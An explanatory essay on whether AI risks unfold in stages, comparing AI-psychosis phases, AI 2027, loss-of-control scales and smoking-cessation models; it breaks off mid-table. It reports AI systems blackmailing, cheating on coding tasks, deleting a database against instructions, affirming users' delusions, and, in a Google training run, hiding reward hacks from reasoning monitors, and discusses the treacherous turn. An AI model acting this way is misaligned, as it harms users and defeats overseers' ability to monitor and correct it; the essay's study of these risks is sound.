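# Testing stage theories of AI risk against deployment data

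## What does it mean to say that an AI risk develops in stages?

A stage theory of AI risk is an account in which harm from artificial intelligence develops through distinct states in a set order. Some of these accounts concern one person, such as a chatbot user who becomes delusional in phases. Others concern catastrophe, meaning harm to a whole society or to humanity. In one, an AI company passes one technical milestone after another until it loses control of its own systems. In another, the small failures of today's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) lead to large ones. Psychologists have used stage theories since the 1980s to describe how people give up smoking or take up exercise. Stage theories are attractive because, if harm does come in stages, an early stage gives warning of a later one and people can fit the remedy to the stage.

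### The claims inside a staged account

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) proposes four phases of "AI psychosis", the popular name for the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms during heavy chatbot use. First, a person uses the chatbot for a mundane task and perhaps mentions being lonely or anxious. The conversation then turns personal, and the person voices an early delusional idea, looking to the chatbot to confirm it. In the third phase, the belief hardens while the person withdraws from others and treats the chatbot as a sole confidant. Finally, the person proposes to act on the belief and asks the chatbot for help.

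This short description contains at least five claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

- The phases are distinct: an early delusion differs in kind from a fixed one, and conviction does not simply rise little by little.
- They come in this order. It could be otherwise, since a person who has already lost touch with friends may turn to a chatbot for that reason and become deluded afterwards.
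- Nobody skips a phase. Yet a person in a manic episode might open a first conversation with the dangerous plan.
- Most cases move on. Au Yeung and colleagues wrote only that "many cases" follow such a course, and they had in mind people who became ill. Mundane use describes nearly everyone who has ever opened a chatbot, so the share who go further is presumably very small.
- The phases take a certain time.

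Au Yeung and colleagues gave each of the four phases three turns of a twelve-turn conversation, a timing they set for their experiment rather than observed in patients. A clinician wrote 16 scripts in which an imaginary user passes through all four phases, and the team ran them on eight language models to see how often the models confirmed the delusion or helped with the harm. The experiment measured how chatbots respond to such a user. Because every script led to the last phase, it could not show whether real users progress this way.

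Accounts of catastrophe also make separate claims about how fast events will happen and in what order. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a dated scenario by a group of forecasters, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superhuman AI during 2027. The group's review of its forecasts, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Its revised *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Both results are evidence against the predicted dates, but not for or against the predicted order of the milestones.

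### The four characteristics of a stage theory

Which of these claims does a stage theory actually need? Weinstein, Rothman and Sutton (1998), in *Stage Theories of Health Behavior*, gave psychologists a definition with four parts:

1. a system of categories that defines the stages;
2. an order among the categories;
3. similar barriers to change for everyone in the same category;
4. different barriers to change for people in different categories.

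A barrier is whatever a person has to get past to make a transition from one stage to the next. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) illustrates the scheme with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. Some householders have never heard of radon. Others know of it but have never thought about testing, are undecided, have decided to test, or have tested. An undecided householder needs a reason to believe that the house is at risk, while one who has decided to test needs a test kit and instructions and gains little from hearing more about the risk.

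A stage theory does not require a strict order. Weinstein and colleagues wrote that people usually pass through all the stages before they act, but that forward movement is "neither inevitable nor irreversible". There is no minimum time in a stage, and some people move so fast that they effectively skip one. A stage may also lie on a side path, as with householders who decide against testing. So a stage theorist need not hold that most cases move on, or that they do so at any given speed, and can accept some skipping. But the theorist must hold that different factors move people forward at different stages. If the same factors did so at every stage, one remedy would work for everybody and the stages would be unnecessary.

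Sutton (2005), in *Stage Theories of Health Behaviour*, reduced the matter to a small worked example. Take three stages and five causal factors, *a* to *e*. The chance of moving from Stage I to Stage II depends on *a*, *b* and *c*, and the chance of moving from Stage II to Stage III depends on *c*, *d* and *e*:

P(I → II) = f(*a*, *b*, *c*)

P(II → III) = g(*c*, *d*, *e*)

Factor *c* may appear in both equations, even with equal strength, because the two sets still differ in their other factors. Sutton also pointed out that a theory with only two stages has a single forward transition, so it cannot contain a claim that different transitions have different causes. "Small failures come before large ones" is a two-stage theory unless someone adds a third stage.

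The account of chatbot delusion only partly meets this definition. Au Yeung and colleagues listed things that may make a person vulnerable initially, such as an existing disorder or a habit of treating the chatbot as human. They placed the start of mutual reinforcement between user and chatbot in the phase of early delusion. In the next phase, they wrote, the beliefs "continue to amplify", which sounds like the same process continuing. They described isolation as a feature of this later phase, but it is unclear whether isolation also helps cause it. If it does not, the two phases may be a single gradual process divided at an arbitrary point.

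### Continuum theories and scales of severity

The alternative to a stage theory is a continuum theory, in which cases differ only in degree along one scale. In Sutton's example, the likelihood that people do something rises linearly with the strength of their intention to do it. A researcher could cut the intention scale in half and label the halves Stage I and Stage II, but Sutton called these "pseudostages". The cut is arbitrary, and people with a weak intention may still act without first acquiring a strong one. Everyone has a position on the scale, whereas in the radon example some people have no opinion because they have never heard of the gas. The same causes also work with the same strength everywhere along the scale, so the same intervention suits everyone.

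Patients can appear to move through distinct stages even when the underlying change is continuous. Suppose that conviction in a delusion runs from 0 to 10 and that a psychiatrist labels 4 to 6 "early delusion" and 7 to 10 "fixed delusion". Every patient whose conviction rises gradually from 1 to 9 will pass through both labels in order. A record of patients doing so would therefore fit both a stage theory and a continuum theory. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis is a distinct clinical entity, describes the typical case without phases, as everyday use followed by a gradual spiral in which the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would have to know whether each transition needs something different. For example, a chatbot that questions odd ideas might help a user with an early delusion but do nothing for one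 whose belief is fixed, who may need a doctor or a friend.

Archaeologists also disagree about whether prehistoric people made stone tools in distinct stages or in a continuous process. *Stage and continuum approaches in prehistoric biface production* describes stages as useful for describing and comparing tools, but allows that they "may or may not be real". That seems a fair attitude to labels in general. A clinician, for example, may find four phases useful for taking notes, whatever the underlying process is.

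A severity scale, by contrast, sorts events by how bad they are, without claiming that they progress from one level to the next. Doctors grade burns by degree, for example, but a third-degree burn need not begin as a first-degree one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built such a scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They then plotted the 12 by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used one cost estimate for both axes, so the plot effectively has one dimension. The lowest level, "deviation", covers harm below about $1.4 billion that people can easily contain. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can still contain,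 though doing so is costly, and "strict loss of control" covers permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction.

The idea that the scale describes stages comes from two remarks by Stix and colleagues: some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events, and a scenario may cascade from one category into the next. These are conjectures about movement between categories, and they need their own evidence. The scale itself doesn't require a system to pass through deviation before it reaches catastrophe.

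Two other kinds of scheme resemble stage theories. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drew step-by-step pathways from hazard to harm, for instance from a model with biological capabilities to the release of a pathogen and then to mass deaths. Such a pathway shows how a harm could happen, but not how many cases that enter the path reach its end or whether other routes lead to the same harm. A post on the blog Unfolding Atlas uses training, deployment and diffusion through the economy as categories for sorting AI risks, and its author concedes that the risks "almost certainly won't arrive in sequence".

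### The unit of a theory

Every stage theory has a unit, the thing that passes through the stages. In the radon example, the unit is a householder. In accounts of AI risk, it may be a user, an agent, a company or a society, and evidence about one of these can be useless for testing a theory about another.

Even within a single stage theory, the unit that the stages describe can differ from the unit in the data. The phases of chatbot delusion describe a person, while a usage log typically consists of conversations. A delusion may develop over months and hundreds of chats, some of them with a different chatbot. A researcher who reads one conversation that begins with a request for help with a dangerous plan might conclude that the user skipped three phases, when the user may have gone through them in earlier conversations.

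The gap between conversations and societies is wider. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they depend on human labour and thought, and that people will lose influence as AI replaces both. Their indicators describe whole societies. One is labour's share of national output, which has been around 60% in the US for over a century. The number of conversations in which people ask a chatbot to make a decision for them could double without changing that share. The share could also fall without any chatbot user behaving differently, if a firm handed a whole department's work to agents. Researchers also have far fewer cases to study at this scale. They can count how many of a million users move from one phase to the next, but there are only a few leading AI companies and one world economy.

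### Four accounts of AI risk

Four accounts recur in discussions of how AI harm unfolds. Only two are stage theories in the psychologists' sense, and both qualify with reservations. The table lists the unit and stages of each account.

| Account | Unit | Stages | Last stage observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of chatbot-related delusion | A user | Mundane use; early delusion; fixed belief and isolation; action on the belief | Harmful action, in individual press reports |
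| *AI 2027* | A leading AI company | Unreliable agents; coding automation; superhuman coder; superhuman AI researcher; superintelligence; takeover or slowdown | Coding automation |
| From minor agent failures to loss of control | An AI agent, or all the agents in use | Deviation; bounded loss of control; strict loss of control | Deviation |
| Gradual disempowerment | A society | Relative disempowerment; absolute disempowerment | Neither |

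The phases of chatbot-related delusion are intended as a stage theory, but its causes are only partly specified. The entry for the last phase needs caution because some of the people it covers may never have gone through the earlier phases. *An Echo Chamber of One* mentions press reports of people who attempted or died by suicide after apparent encouragement from a chatbot, but it treats these cases as a harm beyond delusion.

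*AI 2027* has the form of a detailed stage theory. Its accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as a system that does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. Since coding is part of AI research, the coder cannot come after the researcher, and no observation could upset that part of the order. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the two would arrive together. They name barriers specific to the gap between the two milestones: the need for new training environments, more computing power or new science. But in their simulation, the boost that AI gives to research rises smoothly from one milestone to the next, as it would in a model of a continuum.

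People often read the other two accounts as stage theories. The path from minor agent failures to loss of control combines a severity scale with a conjecture. Stix and colleagues discuss two present-day cases, a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions and a shopping agent that bought something without asking, and class both as deviation.

Gradual disempowerment is closer to a continuum theory. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less extreme version, relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of economic influence. In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share, which also suggests a continuum. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss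 of influence to become effectively irreversible. If there is a point past which people can no longer win influence back, it would be a real boundary between stages.

### Terms for reading the evidence

Deployment data are records of AI systems in real use, such as usage logs, incident reports, transcripts that users share and health records. Unlike laboratory tests, they cover real users and conditions, but they omit cases that nobody recorded or reported.

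The base rate of an event is how common it is in the whole population. If one adult in ten has a headache on a given day, then about one in ten of those who ate toast for breakfast will have a headache too, even if toast has no effect on headaches. Likewise, some people developed psychosis every year before chatbots existed, and where chatbots are common, some of the people who develop it will have been using one, even if the chatbot played no part.

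A denominator is the number of occasions on which an event could have happened. Ten bicycle accidents at a crossing are alarming if a hundred cyclists use it in a year, but much less so if a million do. One deleted database is hard to interpret without knowing how many jobs agents completed.

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended badly. Someone who interviews only divorced couples will hear about early quarrels and may conclude that they lead to divorce, even though couples who stayed together quarrelled too. Au Yeung and colleagues drew on a review of 17 possible cases of AI psychosis. None had been clinically validated, and all came from the media, which does not report on users who began the same way and then lost interest.

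A common cause is a third factor that produces both an earlier event and a later one. For example, a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and brings a storm, so holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Many of the people in the reported cases of AI psychosis already had a mental health condition, and clinicians have seen heavy chatbot use in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The illness may have produced both the heavy chatbot use and the delusion that followed, in which case taking away the chatbot would not have prevented the delusion.

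## Can a staged account of AI catastrophe be refuted?

A common objection to accounts of AI catastrophe is that no observation could count against them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection in detail against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Barnett and his co-authors co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they write, expect its work to destroy the world.

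Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained with today's methods will acquire preferences very unlike human ones, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They divide this future into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their safety methods only in the "before", but the methods have to work on the first try in the "after".

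### The charge against the book

Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about the effects of training have testable consequences for the systems that companies have already trained. They concede that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for future superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence about existing systems in an online appendix. They list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's Claude models, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They think a theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and cheat, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better.

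The two sides also disagree about what AI's good behaviour shows. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training did not cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly and an AI with any of many different goals could act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could explain away anybody's good behaviour like this. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models and have always declared new evidence compatible with their theory after the fact.

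This charge combines two complaints that are in tension. Barnett and colleagues write that the most natural reading of the theory implies that people would catch AI systems plotting. If so, the theory makes a prediction about present systems that has failed so far. That would be a reason to think the theory wrong, not untestable. The complaint that it is unfalsifiable is fair only against a revised version that fits friendly and hostile behaviour equally well.

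### Claims that are hard to check

The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence could in principle be refuted by building one and seeing whether people survive, but nobody who took the claim seriously would run that test. A claim can be true even if it is hard to check. Nobody had seen the far side of the Moon until 1959, but statements about its craters were already true or false. Great confidence in a claim that nobody can check does deserve suspicion, though, and the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses great confidence.

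The same difficulty affects people who expect AI to turn out well. If no present observation could count against the claim that AI will destroy humanity, none could support the claim that it won't. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, therefore asks optimists to say how humanity will survive. It identifies four ways: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that stop it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Each has problems. A ban, for instance, needs worldwide agreement, although every country would gain by continuing the research. The paper shows that stories of survival may be as speculative as stories of destruction, but doubts about survival are not evidence that a catastrophe would develop in any particular order.

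A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carried a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, offered a different defence. The commenter wrote that the argument for AI risk is logical, that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, and that people dismiss experiments that do produce it as artificial. This may be a good defence of the conclusion, but it means giving up the early stages, because observers have nothing to look for if nothing distinctive has to happen before the end.

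However, people who predict a final event can also predict earlier ones. A volcanologist who forecasts an eruption can also forecast small earthquakes and swelling ground, and those forecasts can be proved wrong weeks before the eruption is due. Barnett and colleagues describe a period in which similar tests of AI might be possible. They expect many systems to fall between harmless and all-powerful, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world either. They argue that developers will find and fix problems during this period, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

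Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a gradual transition would help. They compare AI to captive dragons, which would roast their captors once mature, whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist and so cannot show anything about the effect of slow growth. Still, the analogy raises a difficulty, because captors who watched only how tame the young dragons were might learn nothing about how the adults would behave.

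### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals. While it is weak, it does better by cooperating, because they would retrain it or switch it off if it disobeyed. Once it could win a conflict, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. In this account cooperation comes before takeover, but during the first stage the system looks exactly like one whose developers have succeeded.

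Good behaviour is therefore almost no evidence of whether an AI system is harmless or waiting for its chance. If both kinds of system would behave well this year with a probability of 0.99, a year of good behaviour leaves the odds between them unchanged. Barnett and colleagues are right that it gives no reason to believe in a plot, but it also gives no reason to reject one. People dismiss the idea of poisoned cookies because office workers have shared food countless times and poisonings are extremely rare. No such base rate exists for AI systems that could defeat humanity. The two sides start from different probabilities, and the behaviour of weak systems cannot bring those probabilities closer.

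Besides observing the outward behaviour of AI models, developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A plan to deceive might appear there, but training can make this reasoning less informative.

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run penalized "reward hacks", tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and the penalty also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this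 pressure on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

As a rough estimate, if the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem was going away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

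These figures show that a signal can disappear while the behaviour it indicates becomes more common, so a stage that nobody observes may still have happened. The run was not a treacherous turn, since nothing in the figures suggests that the model was waiting for an opportunity.

### How much an observation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one theory over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. To update the odds on the theory, one multiplies them by this ratio:

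odds after = odds before × P(observation | theory) / P(observation | rival)

Suppose that a theory of catastrophe includes three early stages, and all three occur. Each had a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.8 if its rival is true. Each stage therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the theory by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and together they multiply them by 1.125³, or about 1.42. Someone who began with a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should end with about 14%. The increase is small because the rival also predicted that each stage would probably occur.

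Suppose a single stage has a probability of 0.6 under the theory and 0.1 under the rival. If the stage occurs, the odds are multiplied by 6 and the theory's probability rises from 10% to 40%. More than fifteen of the safer predictions would have to come true to have the same effect. If this riskier prediction fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the odds fall by more than half.

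Even 1.42 may be too high. Multiplying the three ratios assumes that the stages occur independently under each theory. If a common cause such as cheaper computing power produces all three, the other two are nearly certain once the first occurs, whichever theory is true, so observing all three provides little more evidence than observing the first.

### What *AI 2027* and its main rival both expect

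The overlap between *AI 2027* and its best-known rival, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), is unusually well documented. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, not to a separate, superintelligent species. They expect AI to change the economy gradually because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues against six of their theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

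In July 2025 people from both sides attended a two-day workshop and looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they did not find any. The two teams then wrote a joint article for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), about what they both expected. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed on the following points, among others:

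- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only modestly, because some other part will hold it back.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
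- AI systems will continue to be misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions, often in ways that tests miss.

Rising benchmark scores, partly automated research and misbehaving models are about as likely under Narayanan and Kapoor's account as under *AI 2027*, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept unreliable agents and the automation of coding. Reaching the early milestones of *AI 2027* would therefore do little to confirm it.

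The date of strong AGI is more informative, even though both sides thought it would probably come after 2028, the *AI 2027* forecasters "only barely". Suppose, for illustration, that they gave a probability of 0.4 to its arrival by the end of 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave 0.02. Arrival by then would multiply the odds in favour of *AI 2027* by 20. If 2029 began without strong AGI, those odds would fall modestly, to about 0.61 (0.6/0.98) of their previous value.

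The two sides disagree most sharply about what happens once AI fully automates AI research. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside limits, such as the need for real-world data, to hold it back. According to the Asterisk article, the two accept that their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if strong AGI is in use within the next decade. This commitment makes their view refutable, but the decisive observation would come late in the sequence, when little time might remain to act on it.

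### The search for questions that divide the two sides

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked systematically for earlier tests. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, debated and proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts and four into questions for longer study. A good question was one whose answer would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or permanent collapse) by 2100.

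One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, while several more years without such a finding would reassure the worried participants. Yet for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were even less useful for narrowing the gap.

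This result partly reflects how far apart the groups were. By the end of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median worried participant put it at 20%. In odds terms, these estimates differ by a factor of about 200. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would move a sceptic from the lower estimate to the higher one. If each observation had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, it would take about 45. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

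A related study from the institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), was more successful at finding informative questions. It drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. Those for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The top question in the comparison asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Knowing the answer was rated about 6% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction, compared with about 0.3% for the best question from the websites. With only eight raters, the exact figures mean little, but the contrast is plausible. Superforecasters learn most from concrete harm, but deaths on that scale would come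 too late to serve as an early warning.

### Ways to escape refutation

Defenders of a staged account can protect it from unwelcome evidence in several ways, each of which makes the account less useful.

- They can leave out dates. Nobody can then show that a stage is late, but the account no longer tells anyone when to act. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's 40%. Most of the disagreement had gone, and so had most of what an observation before 2030 could settle.

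- They can define the stages elastically. An AI that "avoids being shut down" might be one that rents computers from several companies and keeps a spare copy on each, or one that breaks into guarded data centres, which is much harder. A loose definition makes the stage more likely under the theory, but also under its rival. If the probabilities rise from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.9, the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to about 1.06. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this with numerical thresholds. One of their events occurs if, by 2030, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

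- They can answer "not yet". This is legitimate if they accept the cost of waiting. Suppose that a stage is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years if the theory is true, and will never arrive if the rival is true. After five years without it, the odds on the theory should have halved. A defender who simply begins a new ten-year period ignores that loss. The *AI 2027* forecasters, by contrast, published their revisions: between April and November 2025 their median dates for strong AGI moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

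- They can reply that the stage has happened but is hidden. Google's training run shows that this is sometimes true. However, Google could detect the silent shortcuts because they left signs in the model's solutions. A defender who says that a stage is hidden should likewise name a trace that it would leave and that the rival theory would not lead one to expect. Without such a trace, the absence of evidence cannot support the theory, and the hidden stage cannot warn anyone of the next.

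## What did psychology learn from testing its stage theories?

Psychologists can test a stage theory far more directly than anyone can test a theory of AI catastrophe, because they have thousands of people to study and a failed prediction harms nobody. Yet two of their theories, one about how people change unhealthy habits and one about how they grieve, became very popular before researchers had tested them well.

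### The transtheoretical model

James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente developed the transtheoretical model in the 1980s from research on smokers, and psychologists have since applied it to exercise, diet and many other habits. Sutton, in *Stages*, describes it as the dominant stage model in health psychology. The usual version sorts smokers and ex-smokers into five stages:

- **Precontemplation:** the person smokes and is not thinking of quitting in the next six months.
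- **Contemplation:** the person is seriously thinking of quitting in the next six months.
- **Preparation:** the person is seriously thinking of quitting in the next 30 days and has already managed to stop for at least 24 hours in the past year.
- **Action:** the person quit within the last six months.
- **Maintenance:** the person quit more than six months ago.

People may relapse and go through the stages several times before they quit smoking for good. Prochaska and Velicer's *The Transtheoretical Model of Health Behavior Change* adds a sixth stage, termination, for people who are no longer tempted to smoke.

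The model has practical appeal. According to the *Detailed Overview* from the University of Rhode Island, the model's home institution, about 40% of American smokers were in precontemplation, 40% in contemplation and only 20% in preparation. A course that teaches people how to quit next week is of little use to most of them. If the model is right, a doctor can identify a smoker's stage with a few questions and offer whatever helps people reach the next one.

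### The dispute over the time limits

The stages-of-change model separates smokers partly by time limits of 30 days and six months, although nothing in particular happens to a smoker at either point. A smoker who plans to quit in 29 days may be in the preparation stage, but waiting two more days would put the same smoker in contemplation. The psychologist Robert West argued in the journal Addiction in 2005 that such arbitrary lines cannot mark genuine stages and that researchers should abandon the model. Sutton also objects that different time limits would put different numbers of people in each stage, which suggests that the stages are divisions of a continuous scale.

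Under the questionnaire's definition of preparation, a smoker who has never tried to quit cannot be in this stage, however firmly they plan to quit. They would first have to stop for a day and then start smoking again. Anyone whose first attempt succeeds therefore skips the stage, but only because of how it is defined. A Dutch version of the model avoids this problem by using only intention to define the stages before quitting.

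The measurements are also rough. In one comparison that Sutton cites, 49% of the smokers whom the questionnaire put in precontemplation counted as contemplators on a readiness ladder from 0 to 10. When other researchers gave people the same questions twice within a short time, agreement between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some people who seem to have moved forward or back a stage have probably just answered differently.

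One defense of the model is that its time limits reflect real differences in the risk of relapse. *Transtheoretical Model or Stages of Change Health Behavior Change*, a summary of the model, cites a US Surgeon General's report in which 43% of people who had not smoked for 12 months went back to regular smoking, and the risk fell to 7% only after five years. These figures are a good reason to keep supporting people long after they quit, but they show that the risk declines with time, not that it drops suddenly at six months.

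Another reply is that a person's stage predicts what happens next. Norcross, Krebs and Prochaska, in *Stages of Change*, combined 39 studies of 8,238 psychotherapy patients and found a moderate association between stage and therapy outcome (an effect size of 0.46, just under half a standard deviation). A continuum theory also predicts this association, since patients who are more ready to change should do better.

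*Measuring Stages of Change* (2013) accepts the criticisms of the questionnaire but argues that stages still describe readiness better than a continuum does. The model's developers at the University of Rhode Island are less clear. Their *Overview* calls the stages "ordered categories along a continuum of motivational readiness", which is close to the critics' view. Supporters of stages also disagree about how many there are. *Stage and non-stage theories of behavior and behavior change* (2007), a reply from Rhode Island to a rival theorist, defends five stages against two or three.

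### Looking for breaks between stages

Weinstein, Rothman and Sutton, whose 1998 paper supplied the four-part definition of a stage theory, also described ways to test one. The easiest is to look for discontinuity. Researchers sort people into stages, measure something such as their confidence that they can quit, and compare the averages. The averages should lie on a straight line if the stages are just divisions of one continuous scale, but if the stages are real, confidence might jump between two of them and hardly change between the others.

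A jump in one factor proves little, because nobody knows how far apart the stages are. Suppose confidence averages 20, 30 and 60 in three successive stages. The jump at the end might mark a boundary, or the third stage might just be further from the second than the second is from the first. A second factor helps to distinguish these explanations. If worry about illness averages 20, 50 and 60 in the same stages, no spacing makes both lines straight. Even then, worry may just reach its ceiling early.

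The transtheoretical model has mixed results on this test. The University of Rhode Island reports that confidence rises and temptation falls continually across the five stages, roughly as a continuum theory would predict. But the techniques people use to change differ by stage. Smokers use "consciousness raising", such as recalling information about how to stop, most in the earlier stages, and "stimulus control", such as removing things from the home that remind them of smoking, most in the later ones. This is better evidence for stages, since different activities seem to matter at different times.

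It is still weak evidence because it is cross-sectional, meaning it compares different people at a single time. Quitting may lead someone to throw out the ashtrays, rather than the other way around. Weinstein and colleagues give a similar example. People who have taken a precaution often feel less at risk than those who have not, but it would be a mistake to conclude that feeling safe leads people to take precautions.

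*Applying the transtheoretical model to eating behaviour change* (1999) found that cross-sectional studies generally supported the model's predictions about diet, but that few studies had tested its key claim that different factors matter at different stages. Rothman, in *Initiatives to Motivate Change*, concluded that almost none of the existing research on health behaviour could distinguish a stage theory from a continuum theory. The many favourable studies therefore did little to settle whether people change their behaviour in stages.

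### Following people over time

A stronger test is to follow the same people and see which factors predict each transition. *Can transtheoretical model measures predict relapse from the action stage of change* (2006) looked for predictors of relapse in ex-smokers who had called a helpline. It followed 247 people between their three-month and six-month interviews, and 204 people between six months and a year. The boundary between action and maintenance falls at about six months, so a stage theorist would expect the predictors to differ between the two periods.

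Some predictors of relapse among people who had quit smoking changed over time. Low confidence, weak determination and strong temptation predicted relapse consistently, which a stage theory allows. However, the predictors that changed may have done so gradually as people got used to not smoking. To show that there is a boundary at six months, researchers would need to compare several shorter periods and find that the predictors changed at six months and not at other times.

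Following people over time also cannot rule out a common cause. For example, a quiet year at work might both make a smoker determined to quit and help them succeed. Researchers have to intervene to find out what moves people from one stage to the next.

### Matched and mismatched help

If different stages have different barriers, help designed for one stage should work poorly at another. Researchers can test this by giving some people help that matches their stage and others help that does not. Weinstein and colleagues consider this perhaps the best test of a stage theory. They also suggest giving people two kinds of help in different orders, since the order should matter if the stages are real, but such experiments are very difficult to run.

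Weinstein and three colleagues carried out a matching experiment with 1,897 homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, a city with high levels of radon. Some were undecided about testing their homes, and others had decided to test but had not yet ordered a kit. One five-minute video showed evidence of high radon levels in local homes, and another explained how to do a test and came with an order form. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to receive one of these videos, a longer video combining them, or no further video, and interviewed everyone again nine or ten weeks later.

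| Video received | Undecided people who decided to test or ordered a kit | Undecided people who ordered a kit | People already planning to test who ordered a kit |
|---|---|---|---|
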